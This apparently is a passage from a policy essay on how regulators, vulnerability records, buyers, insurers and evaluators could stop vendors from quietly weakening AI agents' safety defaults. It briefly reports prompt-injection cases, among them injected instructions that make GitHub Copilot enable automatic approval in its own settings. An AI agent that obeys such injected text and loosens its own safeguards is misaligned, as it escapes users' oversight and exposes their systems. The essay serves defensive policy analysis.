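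An FTC case against the video-call company Zoom involved an approval prompt. Apple's Safari browser asked Mac users to confirm before a link opened the Zoom app. In July 2018, Zoom released an update that secretly installed a small web server, which bypassed the prompt. The FTC called this unfair, and its 2021 order requires Zoom to review updates for security flaws and ensure they don't interfere with other companies' security features. The case isn't an exact precedent, because Zoom bypassed Apple's safeguard rather than its own, but it shows that the FTC can treat the loss of a single prompt as an injury to consumers.

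Both cases were slow. Facebook's first settlement came almost two years after the change, and the penalty came almost ten years after. A vendor could release hundreds of versions of an agent in that time. FTC action is therefore more useful as a warning to other vendors than as a way to restore a lost default.

### Guidance and pledges

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began its Secure by Design programme in 2023. Software often comes with a hardening guide, a list of settings the customer should tighten after installation. CISA and its partner agencies advised vendors to ship the strict settings instead and publish a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each one.

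In an agent's guide, the vendor might warn that turning off the sandbox lets an injected instruction reach every file the user can open. The guide would mainly help users make choices, but it could also make later erosion easier to see. If a new release turned off the sandbox by default, anyone could compare the change with the vendor's earlier warning.

CISA launched a voluntary pledge in May 2024. Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft were among the first 68 signatories, and the number of signatories later passed 300. The companies promised to show progress within a year on seven goals, one of which was to reduce default passwords. None of the goals commits them to keep other defaults as strict in later releases, and CISA has no penalty for companies that fall short.

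The programme's two leaders left in April 2025, and CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. The advice is still sound, but the agency began 2026 less able to press companies to follow it.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on how to secure agents, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. It has also worked on how to identify agents and control what they may access. A standard for permissions could give vendors a common list of actions to test, but following it would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

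NIST already has relevant rules for organisations that use software. Its catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies follow, requires them to analyse the security effects of a change before making it. An agency could apply this requirement to each agent update, but it would have to do so every few days and might never review a change made through a feature flag.

### Vulnerability records

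The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaw types, has an entry for insecure defaults called CWE-1188. It describes a product that starts with an insecure default that the administrator is meant to change. The entry gives researchers a standard name for the problem and can apply to any version of a product.

A related system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), assigns numbers to individual flaws in particular products. Security teams use these numbers to find which of their programs need an update, so a CVE entry can put more pressure on a vendor than a forum complaint.

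At least one unsafe default in the tools built around agents has received a CVE entry. CVE-2025-49596 concerns MCP Inspector, Anthropic's program for testing the servers that give agents extra tools. By default, older versions accepted requests without checking who had sent them, so a malicious website could run commands on a developer's machine. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.14.1 by adding authentication.

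GitLab's entry on the insecure default in OpenClaw's browser shows that a default can be recorded as a vulnerability even if the project announces it openly.

Other cases are harder to classify. CVE-2025-53773 describes how injected instructions could make GitHub Copilot turn on automatic approval in its own settings. The default was strict, but an attacker could change the setting. In September 2025 the security company Oasis criticised the Cursor editor for leaving its Workspace Trust feature off by default, which let a malicious folder run code as soon as someone opened it. Cursor kept the default because turning the feature on disables the editor's AI functions.

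Many vendors assign CVE numbers for their own products, so they have a strong influence on which complaints are recorded as vulnerabilities. A vendor that deliberately removes a prompt can call the result intended behaviour. CVE records are therefore more likely to include accidental weakening of defaults than deliberate weakening.

### Buyers, insurers and outside evaluators

Large customers can demand more than the law requires. The Cyber Resilience Act expressly lets buyers set stricter requirements for their own use, and EU governments must take its essential requirements into account when they buy covered products. The consultancy Thomas Murray advises companies to cover substantial modifications in their oversight of suppliers and to reassess major releases.

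For agents, that trigger may be too narrow, because a vendor can loosen a default in a minor release or through a flag. A contract could instead require 30 days' notice before any change that lets the agent act with less protection than before. It could also let the customer keep the old default for a fixed period. Anthropic gave Enterprise customers extra time before auto mode became their default, which suggests that vendors will make some allowance for large buyers. Individual subscribers can't negotiate such terms, but they benefit if the vendor decides that one strict default for everyone is easier to maintain than two different ones.

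The US government has relaxed its requirements for software suppliers. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a rule that required them to attest to secure development practices. Each federal agency now decides whether to ask for the attestation.

Insurers could reward companies that keep strict settings. Many cyber insurers already ask whether a business uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy, alleging that the customer had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. They agreed to cancel the policy.

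A company that uses agents might tell its insurer that employees approve every deployment, and then an update could let a classifier approve them instead. The company's answer would become inaccurate even though no one there had changed a setting. This gives the company a reason to use managed settings, but an insurer that asks only at the annual renewal wouldn't notice the change for months. Some insurers have also moved to exclude AI-related losses from business policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover these losses has little reason to check an agent's defaults.

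Public indexes help buyers compare what vendors disclose. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. An annual index can embarrass companies that publish little, but agents' defaults can change several times between editions.

Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could follow changes more closely. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November, each with a defined scope.

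The terms of their access determine whether these evaluators may examine product defaults. METR's reports on Anthropic this autumn covered the risks of misaligned models and the speed of AI research. Someone with access to Claude Code's flags and internal test results could find out things that aren't in a changelog, such as how often the classifier misses dangerous actions that go beyond a user's request. An evaluator assigned only to the model might never look at the permission system around it.

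### Binding rules and unread prompts

Anthropic's argument against approval prompts also applies to any law requiring them, since such a law could have kept users with the weaker protection. The EU ran into a similar problem with its cookie rules, which led websites to ask for consent so often that many people dismiss the banners without reading them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to reduce the number of banners.

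The Cyber Resilience Act mostly avoids this mistake because it sets a goal and lets vendors choose the technology. But this also lets a vendor call almost any new mechanism an adequate replacement. Authorities could limit this by asking for test results that compare the old and new defaults on the same actions, including results for careful users and how often each default wrongly blocks harmless actions. A vendor with a better classifier should be able to provide these results.

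Voluntary correction can be much faster than enforcement. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its 60-second timer before any regulator could have opened a case. Legal duties are more useful for changes that users can't see, because a vendor that has to document the risk in advance can't count on the change going unnoticed.

The consent rule in the Facebook settlement would also suit agents better than a requirement to keep prompts. A vendor could freely change its default for new users, but would have to ask existing users before reducing their protection. Each existing user would have to answer only one question per change.
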